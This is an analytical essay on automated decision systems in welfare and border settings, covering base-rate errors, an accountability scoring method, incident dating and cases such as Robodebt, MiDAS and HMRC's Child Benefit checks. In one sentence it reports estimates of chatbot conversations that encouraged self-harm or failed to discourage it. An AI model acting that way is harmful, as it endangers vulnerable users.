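# AI failures in settings with weak oversight as early warnings

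## The claim and the settings it covers

Government agencies use automated systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, which travellers to question and which prisoners to release. Some use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to past data, while others apply fixed rules or compare databases. The people affected are often poor, foreign or in custody. Many never learn that a computer played a part in their case, and those who do may lack a lawyer or have good reason not to antagonise the agency handling it.

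A low-accountability setting is one where the people affected by an AI system get little notice or redress, and outsiders can rarely inspect the system or penalise its errors. An affected person is anyone about whom the system produces a score, flag, match or summary, whether or not they know it. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the system on people, not the developer that built it.

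Several writers argue that AI harms people in settings with weak oversight before it harms anyone else, and that the wider public should treat those failures as early warnings. If they are right, anyone who monitors AI through complaints and press reports will learn of its failures late.

### Where the claim comes from

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks traces the idea to a conversation in the early 2000s with a young mother on welfare, whom she calls Dorothy. Dorothy's caseworker routinely looked through the purchase records from her Electronic Benefit Transfer card, which carries US welfare benefits. Dorothy told Eubanks that poor women were the test subjects for surveillance technology, and that she should watch what happened to them because she would be next. Eubanks wrote in The American Prospect (2014) that designers test the most sweeping tools in what she called "low rights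 environments": poor communities, repressive social programmes, dictatorships, and military and intelligence operations. People there expect little political accountability or transparency. She predicted that systems tested on them would "eventually be used on everyone".

One of her examples is a loudspeaker that projects painful sound. A military contractor developed it after the bombing of the warship USS Cole in 2000, and in 2009 it dispersed protesters at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh. The loudspeaker contains no AI and worked as its makers intended in both places, so the example shows the spread of a tool but not of a malfunction.

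Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) applied the argument to three American public services. Indiana paid IBM to replace most of its welfare caseworkers with an automated process that applied fixed rules, without machine learning. Los Angeles ranked homeless people for housing by a vulnerability score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used statistical regression on public records to predict child abuse. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, thought that the Indiana system had gone terribly wrong, that the Los Angeles one had gone somewhat wrong, and that the Pennsylvania one was very hard to judge. She also used airport screening to complicate the prediction that such tools will eventually be used on everyone. Screening reached the general public in the United States, but wealthier travellers can buy their way into a lighter version. A tool may therefore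 spread widely and still miss the people whose complaints would count most.

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, made a parallel argument about borders. *Technological Testing Grounds* (Molnar, 2020) drew on interviews with more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers and other migrants in Belgium and Greece. It found that people crossing borders often lack the redress and oversight available to more powerful groups, and that many of those Molnar met in Brussels did not know which technologies they had encountered on the way. Her later chapter, *Territorial and Digital Borders and Migrant Vulnerability Under a Pandemic Crisis* (Molnar, 2021), described migrants as guinea pigs for tools that developers then bring to the wider population. Explaining part of the mechanism in a Texas Observer interview, *‘Tech Doesn’t Just Stay at the Border’*, she said that border officers have wide legal discretion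 and that, when something goes wrong, the company can blame the agency that used its product while the agency blames the company.

Her example of spread was the robot dog, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced for the border in 2022 and New York's police unveiled a year later. But New York's police had already leased one in 2020 and given it up in 2021 after a public outcry.

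Borders served this purpose long before AI. *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US* (Jefferson, 2022) reports that the US immigration service installed an electronic fence on the Mexican border in 1970, using a network of ground sensors that the Defense Department had developed for Vietnam. Life & Letters (2025), a University of Texas magazine, summarises research by Iván Chaar López showing that the sensors often raised false alarms or missed real crossings, yet officials remained very enthusiastic. People in government knew about these faults, but that did little to bring the technology into question.

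The newest version of the claim concerns immigration enforcement as a whole. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, argues that the US government first aimed much of its post-2001 surveillance apparatus at noncitizens, for whom constitutional protections are weakest and courts defer most to the government. Watchlists and biometric databases then grew to cover everyone. Mackler, an immigration lawyer, expects AI to follow the same path faster, since a targeting model built for immigration enforcement needs only different data to be used on citizens. She also cites records from freedom-of-information litigation, which show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. But at Customs and Border Protection, the public list of about 60 active uses now roughly matches the 62 active systems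 in the records.

Mackler's evidence for spread from noncitizens to citizens is mostly the history of legal powers and databases. She does not trace a particular AI tool with a known fault from one group to the other. Eubanks and Molnar leave the same gap, which comes from treating several claims as one.

### Four claims that can be true separately

- Earlier use: deployers introduce a given kind of tool in low-accountability settings before they introduce it elsewhere.
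- Greater harm per use: the same number of decisions harms more people there, or harms them more severely.
- Longer concealment: more time passes there before outsiders learn of the harm.
- Transfer: a failure found there later recurs in another setting, for the same cause.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. General-purpose chatbots reached the public in 2022, well before the UK Home Office tried out a language model that summarises asylum interviews, so the claim of earlier use is false for that technology. Each use could still do more harm in asylum cases, where a mistaken summary may contribute to a refusal of protection. Mistakes could also stay hidden longer, because an applicant who never sees the summary cannot point them out.

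Transfer needs the most care because writers often show only that a tool has spread, by finding the same product in a second place. To show transfer, an investigator must identify the cause of the first failure and find the same cause at work again. The direction of the spread also matters. Molnar reports that the prison telephone company Securus Technologies, which coerced US prisoners into giving voiceprints, later won business in immigration detention. Because this expansion was from one low-accountability setting to another, it gives the general public no reason to expect the same treatment.

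The claims are also in tension. A failure in a welfare office is a useful warning to a bank or a hospital only if it transfers to those settings, and the longer it stays hidden, the less advance notice they get. A setting could therefore be the first to suffer and still warn nobody. There would still be good reason to monitor it for the sake of the people in it, but these writers stress its value as a warning to others.

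### How a flagging system produces errors

Many of the tools in dispute are flagging systems. They use the deployer's data on each person, such as income records or past contact with an agency, to compute a score or check a rule. They then flag everyone above a threshold. The deployer decides what happens to the people flagged. A caseworker may read the file, or payments may stop the same day.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claimants, 2% of whom are ineligible. The system catches 80% of the ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 5% of the eligible ones.

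| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Eligible | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 4,900 are false positives, that is, people whom the system wrongly flags. About 75% of flags are therefore wrong. The agency could nonetheless say truthfully that the system classifies 94.7% of claimants correctly. (A system that flagged nobody would score 98%.)

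The share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*], where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of true cases the system catches, and *f* is the share of other people it wrongly flags. If 2% of people are ineligible and the system catches 80% of them, the agency would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 1.6% for half its flags to be right.

A larger share of a tool's flags can be wrong simply because the tool moves from a narrow group to a broad one. If the agency had first tried the same system on claims that investigators already suspected, 20% of which were ineligible, only 20% of the flags would have been wrong. When the agency extended the unchanged software to all claimants, that share would have risen to 75%.

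Allegheny County's tool for predicting child abuse is a real example of the problem. The county has 1.23 million people but only a handful of deaths and near-deaths from abuse each year, too few to support a good model, as Tushnet explains in Jotwell. The developers used substitutes, such as repeat calls to the child abuse hotline and removals of children from their homes. The model therefore predicted what neighbours, officials and courts would do rather than which children would suffer harm. At its accuracy at the time, the tool would have made 3,600 incorrect predictions on the 15,000 abuse reports in 2016. That figure combines false positives and false negatives, so it does not show what share of the tool's flags were wrong. The county also planned a version that would score every newborn, a group in which abuse is presumably rarer than among families already reported to the hotline.

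People worry about different errors depending on their role in the system. Poor families told Eubanks they feared false positives, according to Harvard Law School's account of her book talk. The staff who screened calls worried about children the system would miss. A deployer that listens mainly to its own staff will tend to set the threshold low and accept more false positives.

Some systems' outputs also affect their later inputs. Immigration and Customs Enforcement formerly used an algorithm called Hurricane Score to estimate whether a person under supervision would abscond. Mackler reports that one of its inputs was the level of monitoring the person already received. Closer supervision raised the score, which could then justify even closer supervision.

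### Incidents and exposure

An incident, as used here, is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system harms someone. A false positive may or may not meet this definition. If a caseworker clears the flag within the hour, the claimant may lose nothing, but if the agency stops payments before checking, 4,900 eligible households lose income. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a similar definition. Its explainer *Name it to tame it* includes injury, violations of human rights, and harm to property or communities among the harms that make an event an incident, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, also accepts near harm, so its totals can't be compared with the OECD's without adjustment.

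A total count of incidents also cannot show which setting is more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely deployers use the system, and how often each use does harm. They call the second quantity exposure and define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". In practice, it is the number of people or decisions subject to a system in a given period. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, likewise conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how common the systems are and how often people report incidents.

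Counts of recorded incidents can be badly misleading. For example, two hypothetical agencies might each make 100,000 automated decisions a year. The first harms 1% of people, or 1,000, but only 2% of those cases reach the public record, so it has 20 recorded incidents. The second harms 0.2%, or 200 people, and half of those cases reach the record, so it has 100. Judged by recorded incidents, the first agency looks five times safer, although it harms five times as many people.

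Changes over time can mislead in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the number of conversations in which users sought help with thoughts of self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for its own product to other companies' chatbots. For most welfare and border systems, nobody outside the deployer could make even a rough estimate.

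### Scoring accountability

"Low-accountability" needs a measure, or people will apply the label to whatever has already caused a scandal. The procedure below scores each deployment 0, 1 or 2 on six questions, for a total between 0 and 12. A deployment here means one system used by one deployer during a stated period. Scoring a whole sector would be too coarse, since a welfare department may run one tool openly and another in secret.

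| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deployer tell the person? | No notice | General notice that such tools are in use | Individual notice of the result |
| Can the person contest the result in time? | No route | A route, but the loss usually comes first | The loss waits for the objection |
| Can the person afford to complain? | Cost or fear deters most people | Some free help or protection | Free help and no risk of reprisal |
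| Can outsiders inspect the system? | No access | Partial access, or access only after a lawsuit | Regular access for auditors or researchers |
| Must the deployer report errors? | No duty | Confidential reports, or only the gravest errors | Broad duty, with publication |
| Does the deployer pay for errors? | Rarely or never | Sometimes, after litigation | Routine compensation or penalties |

Asylum Text Analytics, which US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny, scores 1 out of 12. Mackler reports that applicants do not learn of a flag, so the tool scores 0 for notice. It also scores 0 for contest, because officers need special authorisation to raise its findings at interview and an applicant may have no chance to answer them. The score for complaint is 0 because applicants must challenge the same agency that decides whether to protect them,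 often without a lawyer. The tool earns 1 for inspection because outsiders obtained records through litigation. It scores 0 for error reports. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that the only US laws requiring reports of AI incidents were California's and, from 2027, New York's, and both apply to a handful of leading AI developers. The score for cost is 0 because the agency expanded the tool nationally before anyone had approved the legally required privacy assessment, and Mackler records no penalty.

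A driverless taxi service in an American city in 2025 scores very differently, with a total of 9. Riders know they are in a driverless car, and injured pedestrians usually know that one hit them (2). Both can claim damages, but only after a crash (1). American injury lawyers often work for a share of the award, which helps people with serious injuries much more than those with minor ones (1). Regulators can investigate, though the software stays private (1). A federal standing order requires companies to report crashes (2), and Mengesha and colleagues treat such filings as the strongest grade of evidence on harm. The company faces damages claims and can lose its permit (2).

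Both totals involve judgement, so a few rules guide the scoring. Scores should reflect what happens in practice rather than what a policy promises. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that replaced the federal guidance Mackler cites in 2025, sets current policy for US agencies. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must now offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions. Even if that duty covers Asylum Text Analytics, applicants cannot appeal against a flag they never hear about.

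A setting should not get a low oversight score because someone found harm there. If it does, a finding that harm clusters in low-scoring settings only reflects how the settings were scored. The scorer should work from documents that predate the first public report of harm, and ideally should not know whether any harm came to light. Later documents can also mislead in the other direction, because reforms after a scandal make the original setting look better governed than it was.

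Two people should score each deployment independently and write down the evidence for every number. They will disagree on some scores, and they should record those disputes. On the asylum tool, one scorer might give 1 for contest because a refused applicant can take the case before an immigration judge, while the other gives 0 because the hearing concerns the refusal and the flag may never come up. The table covers challenges to the system's result, so 0 is right. Where there isn't enough evidence to choose a score, the scorers should enter "unknown" and report the total as a range, so a score of 3 with two unknowns becomes 3 to 7. They should also set the cut-off for "low" in advance, say 4 or below, and check whether the findings hold with a cut-off of 3 or 5.

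The six separate scores are worth keeping as well as the total, because inspection and error reports directly affect how soon outsiders learn of a failure. A link between low totals and long concealment is therefore partly built into the measure.

### Systems that follow fixed rules

Some of the best-documented failures in welfare involve no machine learning. HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, matched travel records against Child Benefit claims, and Indiana's process ran on rules that people wrote. People disagree about whether such systems count as AI. The European Commission's guidelines under the EU's AI Act, *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), are not binding and call for each system to be assessed on its own characteristics. According to National Law Review, the guidelines exclude, among other things, tools that carry out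 predefined instructions and rule-based systems that do not evolve through data or experience.

A strict definition of AI could therefore exclude much of the evidence for the claim, while a loose one could count a faulty database match as an AI failure. It is sensible to keep these cases, label each by its mechanism (fixed rules or data matching, a statistical score, machine learning, or generated text), and calculate every result with and without the rule-based cases. The arithmetic of false positives is the same for all flagging systems, as are the effects of silence and costly appeals, but the causes of failure differ. A match that confuses two people with similar names can recur wherever someone joins two databases, but it is not a warning that a language model will invent a sentence in an interview summary.

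### Five dates for every failure

To say that harm came first somewhere, or that outsiders learned of it late, an investigator needs dates. Five are enough.

| Date | What to record |
|---|---|
| Start of use | The first day the system affected real people, pilots included |
| First harm | The earliest harm that documents or testimony can establish |
| First internal warning | The earliest sign that someone working for the deployer or developer knew of the fault |
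| Public disclosure | The day people outside the deployer could learn of the failure |
| Correction | The day the fault stopped harming people, which may fall long after an apology or a promise |

Each date needs a source and a margin of error, since the most precise date available may be "spring 2019". The correction can be left blank if none has happened.

Detection lag is the time from first harm to public disclosure. Usable lead time is the time from when outsiders learn of a failure in one setting to the first similar harm in another. It is negative if they learn of the failure after that harm.

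In an invented case, a benefits agency's data match first harms a claimant in March 2021. A member of staff reports the fault in September 2021, and a newspaper reveals it in March 2024, so the detection lag is 36 months. A housing authority has bought the same matching software, and its first tenant suffers the same error in January 2023, so the usable lead time is minus 14 months. If the agency had published the internal report immediately, the housing authority would have had 16 months to act. Better monitoring might recover the 30 months between the internal report and the newspaper story, but a record that gives only the date of the story would not show that gap.

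Measured lags between first harm and disclosure will usually be too short. Investigators often find an earlier victim after the first story appears, which moves the date of first harm back. The average also leaves out failures that nobody has disclosed yet, and a system deployed in 2025 can only have shown a short lag so far. Comparisons between settings should therefore follow each deployment for the same length of time from its start of use, and should include deployments with no known failures.

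## Dating failures in welfare fraud detection

Benefit agencies have left better records of their failures than most other users of automated systems, because courts, auditors and parliamentary committees later obtained their internal documents. The table gives the five dates for cases from Australia, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the two Dutch systems used machine learning.

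| Case | Mechanism | Start of use | First harm | First internal warning | Public disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Data matching, fixed rule | 2015 | 2015 | December 2014 | December 2016 | November 2019 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Machine learning, then a harsh repayment rule | 2013 (model) | Mid-2000s (rule) | March 2017 at the latest | August 2017 | October 2019 (rule) |
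| MiDAS, Michigan | Data matching, fixed rules | October 2013 | Late 2013 | Unclear | Spring 2015 | August 2015; refunds later |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Machine learning | April 2023 (pilot) | 2023, if a needless investigation counts | Before the pilot | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Child Benefit checks, UK | Data matching | March 2024 (pilot) | 2024 | By 2024 for the data's limits, October 2025 for the scale of harm | October 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |

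Some of these dates depend on what counts as the failure. In the Netherlands, for instance, the repayment rule was ruining families years before the model existed.

### Robodebt

Australians on working-age benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had only a total from each employer for a longer period, often a full year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two. If they differed and the person did not supply payslips, the department spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights, treated any excess over reported earnings as undeclared income, and demanded repayment of benefits.

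Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the annual total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. People move on and off benefits because their earnings change, so the method was least reliable for the group the department applied it to.

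The first internal warning came in December 2014, before the first harm, when government lawyers advised that averaging in this way did not fit social security law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme documented this advice in its July 2023 report. The department went ahead despite the advice. By late 2016 an online version was generating about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients began comparing their debts on social media and in the press. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and reported in April 2017, but the scheme continued. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

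Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. People kept receiving these debts for nearly three years after the public learned of the failure, so an early public warning would not have been enough to protect them. The date of first harm is also somewhat uncertain, since staff had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015.

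### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, a model trained on past cases scored applications for the risk of error, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input, and that this was discriminatory. The tax administration had dropped that input in 2018.

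Most of the damage happened after selection. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the benefit for the entire year, often tens of thousands of euros. A separate anti-fraud team treated all the clients of certain childminding agencies as suspects and stopped their payments. The published totals of affected families cover all of this enforcement, so they don't measure how many people the model harmed, although writers on AI often use them that way.

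The lawyer Eva González Pérez was among the first to notice a pattern when she took on families from one childminding agency in 2014. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, wrote a memo saying that the administration had acted wrongly towards such parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families that August, but Palmen's memo did not become public until 2020. In December of that year, a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later.

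An early official estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 30,000. The compensation scheme covers cases from 2005 onward, so an investigator who starts from the model's launch in 2013 would miss about eight years of harm under the repayment rule. The country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of that rule in October 2019.

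### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. When these conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which could include a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. An unsatisfactory answer, or no answer within ten days, could lead to a finding of fraud without any staff involvement. In some cases, MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over a period, as Australia's scheme later did.

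Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state seized part of their wages or their tax refund. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, plus interest.

Claimants' lawyers noticed that their clients' cases looked alike, and a federal lawsuit in April 2015 drew wider attention to the system. The agency ended fully automated findings that August and then reviewed its past decisions. It found that 93% of the first batch of about 22,400 were wrong, as were 85% of all 40,195 fully automated findings once the review was complete. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

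The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates suggests that human involvement helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. It did not help enough, since an agency that says "a human makes the final decision" may still be wrong nearly half the time.

### Smart Check, which Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures with Smart Check, a model that scored applications for social assistance using 15 characteristics of each applicant and suggested which applications staff should investigate before granting benefits. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, left out nationality and other sensitive traits, and hired outside reviewers. It also consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council objected to the project.

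MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in a joint 2025 investigation that the model had wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others in tests on past cases. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap narrowed. It then ran the model on about 1,600 real applications in a three-month pilot in 2023. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

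The two rounds of testing produced different results, so a good result on historical data would have been a poor reason to use the system widely. Amsterdam stood out because it had decided to measure wrong flags for each group before it expanded. The UK's HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) also ran a pilot before its Child Benefit checks, but it interpreted a large number of wrong suspensions as a success.

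### The UK's Child Benefit checks

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it depends on parents to report a move. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to detect unreported moves using passenger details that airlines send to the Home Office.

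The Home Office warned HMRC that this data could not establish where someone lived. Airlines submit it before travel, so it includes passengers who cancelled or missed their flights. HMRC therefore built further checks into a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It removed 79 for reasons such as death or an existing enquiry. Experienced staff then checked payroll tax records and removed another 527, or 12% of the matches, who showed signs of a continuing job in the UK. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

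HMRC found 2,245 of the suspended claimants ineligible, or 61% of the enquiries. Its other Child Benefit checks found 50% ineligible, and HMRC took the higher figure as support for suspending payments immediately. But 1,411 eligible claimants, or 39% of those suspended, lost payments while they proved they were eligible. The first harm therefore dates to 2024, at least ten months before press coverage made the checks notorious.

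Before HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, it changed the staffing, the order of the checks and one of the letters. It had planned to use staff experienced in tax credit investigations, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. Judging whether a payroll record shows a genuine UK job takes experience, and HMRC moved that check from the start of the process to the end. It also replaced the letter it sent about travel to most European countries. The pilot's form had 14 questions, and the new one had 73 over 14 pages. Operations, policy and analytical staff agreed the new order and the new letter at a workshop in May 2025.

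The third change, which nobody had planned, was that the Home Office's matching looked for absences over the past five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. With the longer period, the checks could flag a parent who had lived abroad and returned before having the child they were claiming for.

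Other mistakes came from the travel data. It covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could seem never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, so no airline reports their return to the UK. Some travel records belonged to the wrong person. A payroll check would have caught many of these mistakes, but not those involving self-employed people, whom payroll records do not cover.

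An internal audit later found that no single senior official was responsible for the checks. Nobody formally assessed the risk of changing them, and the cross-government board that had approved the data sharing did not learn of the changes. HMRC considered the changes internal and outside the board's remit, but the board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear of major changes between a pilot and a rollout.

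### How HMRC found out

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries in most weeks of August and early September 2025, then quickly began opening more. Claimants noticed the fault first. HMRC handled 403 calls from people under enquiry in the week beginning 22 September and 1,131 the following week. It realised around the middle of October that it had to act, as MPs and journalists began raising cases too. Even so, it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. By the time it stopped at the end of the month, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

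A monitor watching HMRC's complaint figures would have missed this, because complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. The useful signal was the number of calls per open enquiry, which HMRC could have tracked from the first week.

The National Audit Office credits HMRC with changing its process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. HMRC ran a simpler payroll check on the suspended cases and had automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, gave them four more weeks to reply, and apologised. But the two to four weeks run from October, when the problems became visible, and some families had by then gone without the money since August. HMRC could not say how long it took on average to restore payments. The benefit is worth £44.95 a week to a family with two children at 2026–27 rates.

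The 5,327 claimants whom the payroll check cleared are the best available estimate of how many people wrongly lost payments because HMRC had postponed that check. Another 8,829 turned out to be eligible although the check had not cleared them, and they would probably have lost payments under the pilot's rules too. More than 60% of the wrong suspensions therefore came from the original decision to suspend first and ask afterwards. The rest came from postponing the check, which drew most of the criticism. This split is approximate because the later check was looser than the pilot's.

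### Why the counts differ

Anyone who followed the story in the news could have met very different estimates of how many families HMRC had wrongly suspended. Much of the variation comes from the date of the count. A letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), includes monthly totals for the 2025 rollout:

| Month | Cases closed | Eligible | Ineligible | Share ineligible |
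|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

HMRC could restore an eligible family's payments as soon as it saw a payslip or took a telephone call. Ending a claim took longer, because HMRC had to wait for replies that often never came. At the end of December, a reporter could accurately have written that 92% of the closed cases involved eligible families. Two months later the figure was 59%, because more of the slower cases had closed. HMRC had not reversed many of its earlier decisions.

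Early stories about Northern Irish families were accurate but did not represent the whole country. HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, and 744 of those claimants, or 90%, were eligible.

The percentages in HMRC's statements and in the audit also have different denominators. HMRC's 61% for the pilot is a share of enquiries opened, after the payroll check had removed 527 cases. The National Audit Office added those cases back to make the pilot comparable with the rollout, where the check came late. It found that 54% were ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. Comparing 61% with 38% therefore overstates the decline.

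Appeals account for most of the remaining difference. HMRC reported about 9,500 ineligible claimants in April 2026, while the auditors counted 9,010. HMRC had first judged another 507 claimants ineligible but reopened their cases when they appealed, and the auditors classed those cases as unfinished. Adding them to the auditors' count gives 9,517. By late July, HMRC's own total had fallen to about 9,300.

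None of these totals is an accurate count of who was entitled. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so its "ineligible" group includes some whose circumstances it never established. Telephone confirmation probably let some ineligible people through. HMRC thinks telephone confirmation explains the fall from 54% to 38%, and the auditors agree that it seems likely to have made eligibility easier to confirm. But the five-year window may also have brought in more families who had come home long before, and the published figures cannot separate the two effects.

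### Whether the method was worth pursuing

The National Audit Office called HMRC's travel data pilot an innovative opportunity and blamed the harm on weak governance and risk management. It said HMRC "should not be deterred by this experience". HMRC estimated that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year.

It is reasonable to continue the data matching, because it does find people who have left the country. Even after the rollout went wrong, nearly four in ten of the people investigated could not show that they were entitled to the benefit. That is far above the 2% of Child Benefit spending that HMRC estimates it loses to fraud and error, though the comparison is loose because the 2% is a share of money and covers every cause. A match justifies asking someone about their claim, but not stopping their payments.

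HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 on roughly those terms. It restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys, excluded people travelling from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and gave claimants at least a month to respond before any suspension. It began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled.

Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed by late July were ineligible, compared with 39% in the 2025 rollout. This is encouraging, but it is too early to draw conclusions because HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100 new enquiries, and the ineligible share in the earlier rollout had swung from 8% to 41% as cases closed. He also expects total savings to fall below the £350 million the government forecast in 2024. HMRC proposes to limit the shortfall by lengthening the period over which it looks for absences, this time deliberately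 and with a safeguard for parents whose time abroad came before their claim.

### Universal Credit case reviews

HMRC has shared its experience with the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is considering using travel data for its own benefits. DWP also has a newer project that does involve machine learning. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), published on 19 November, DWP is running a limited live test of a model that picks current Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

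Four weeks earlier, the department had seemed to deny this in a written parliamentary exchange, *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026). Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals proved right, and how the results varied between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Lilian Greenwood, answering for DWP, gave no figures and replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

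Both statements can be true, because a case review is not a fraud investigation. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a page for advisers and claimants, describes the reviews as checks on whether people receive the right amount. A review may reveal an overpayment, an underpayment or possible fraud. If a model chose a claim for review and a member of staff then suspected fraud and referred it, the department could still say that no model had referred it *directly*. Anyone using official answers to date the start of AI use in benefit checks would get the wrong date unless they asked about every step that can lead to an investigation.

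An older DWP model, which looks for fraud in requests for advances (early payments of Universal Credit), shows why the missing figures matter. Big Issue reported in January 2024 that DWP had been suspending payments automatically when this model flagged them, and had stopped after feedback from claimants and MPs. In a later letter to Parliament, DWP said that the model had identified about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected, saving less than £5 million in three years. The 7,000 includes only flags that staff upheld, and nobody can work out the share of false positives without the number they overturned.

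For the new model, a monitor can so far date only the start of use, and only approximately. The reviews that the model feeds are already large and sometimes distressing. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of these reviews. They expect the scheme to reach millions of people in the coming years and question whether the process can remain fair at that scale.

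*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) reports that DWP repeatedly opened reviews of a 64-year-old woman's claim between August 2024 and November 2026, although her doctor had warned it of the danger to her mental health. An independent examiner upheld two of her complaints, and she was offered £250 and then £100. There is no sign that a model selected her for review, but her case shows that a review can do serious harm by itself, so a monitor who counts only wrongly stopped payments will miss some of the people hurt by bad selection.

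### Mechanisms the failures share

When an agency acts before it checks, people selected by mistake lose money. HMRC and the Dutch anti-fraud team stopped payments, while Australia and Michigan imposed debts. In each case, claimants bore the loss until the agency corrected the error. The order of the steps is also one of the easiest things for an outsider to find out, because it appears in the letters claimants receive and can be learned without seeing any code.

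These agencies also made claimants supply the proof, some of which was hard to get, such as payslips from a former employer or evidence of not having moved abroad. If claimants didn't reply, agencies treated the suspicion as confirmed. In Michigan, a missed questionnaire could lead to a finding of fraud. People who are too ill, confused or frightened to answer are then counted as successful detections, so a high hit rate may partly reflect how hard the letter was to answer.

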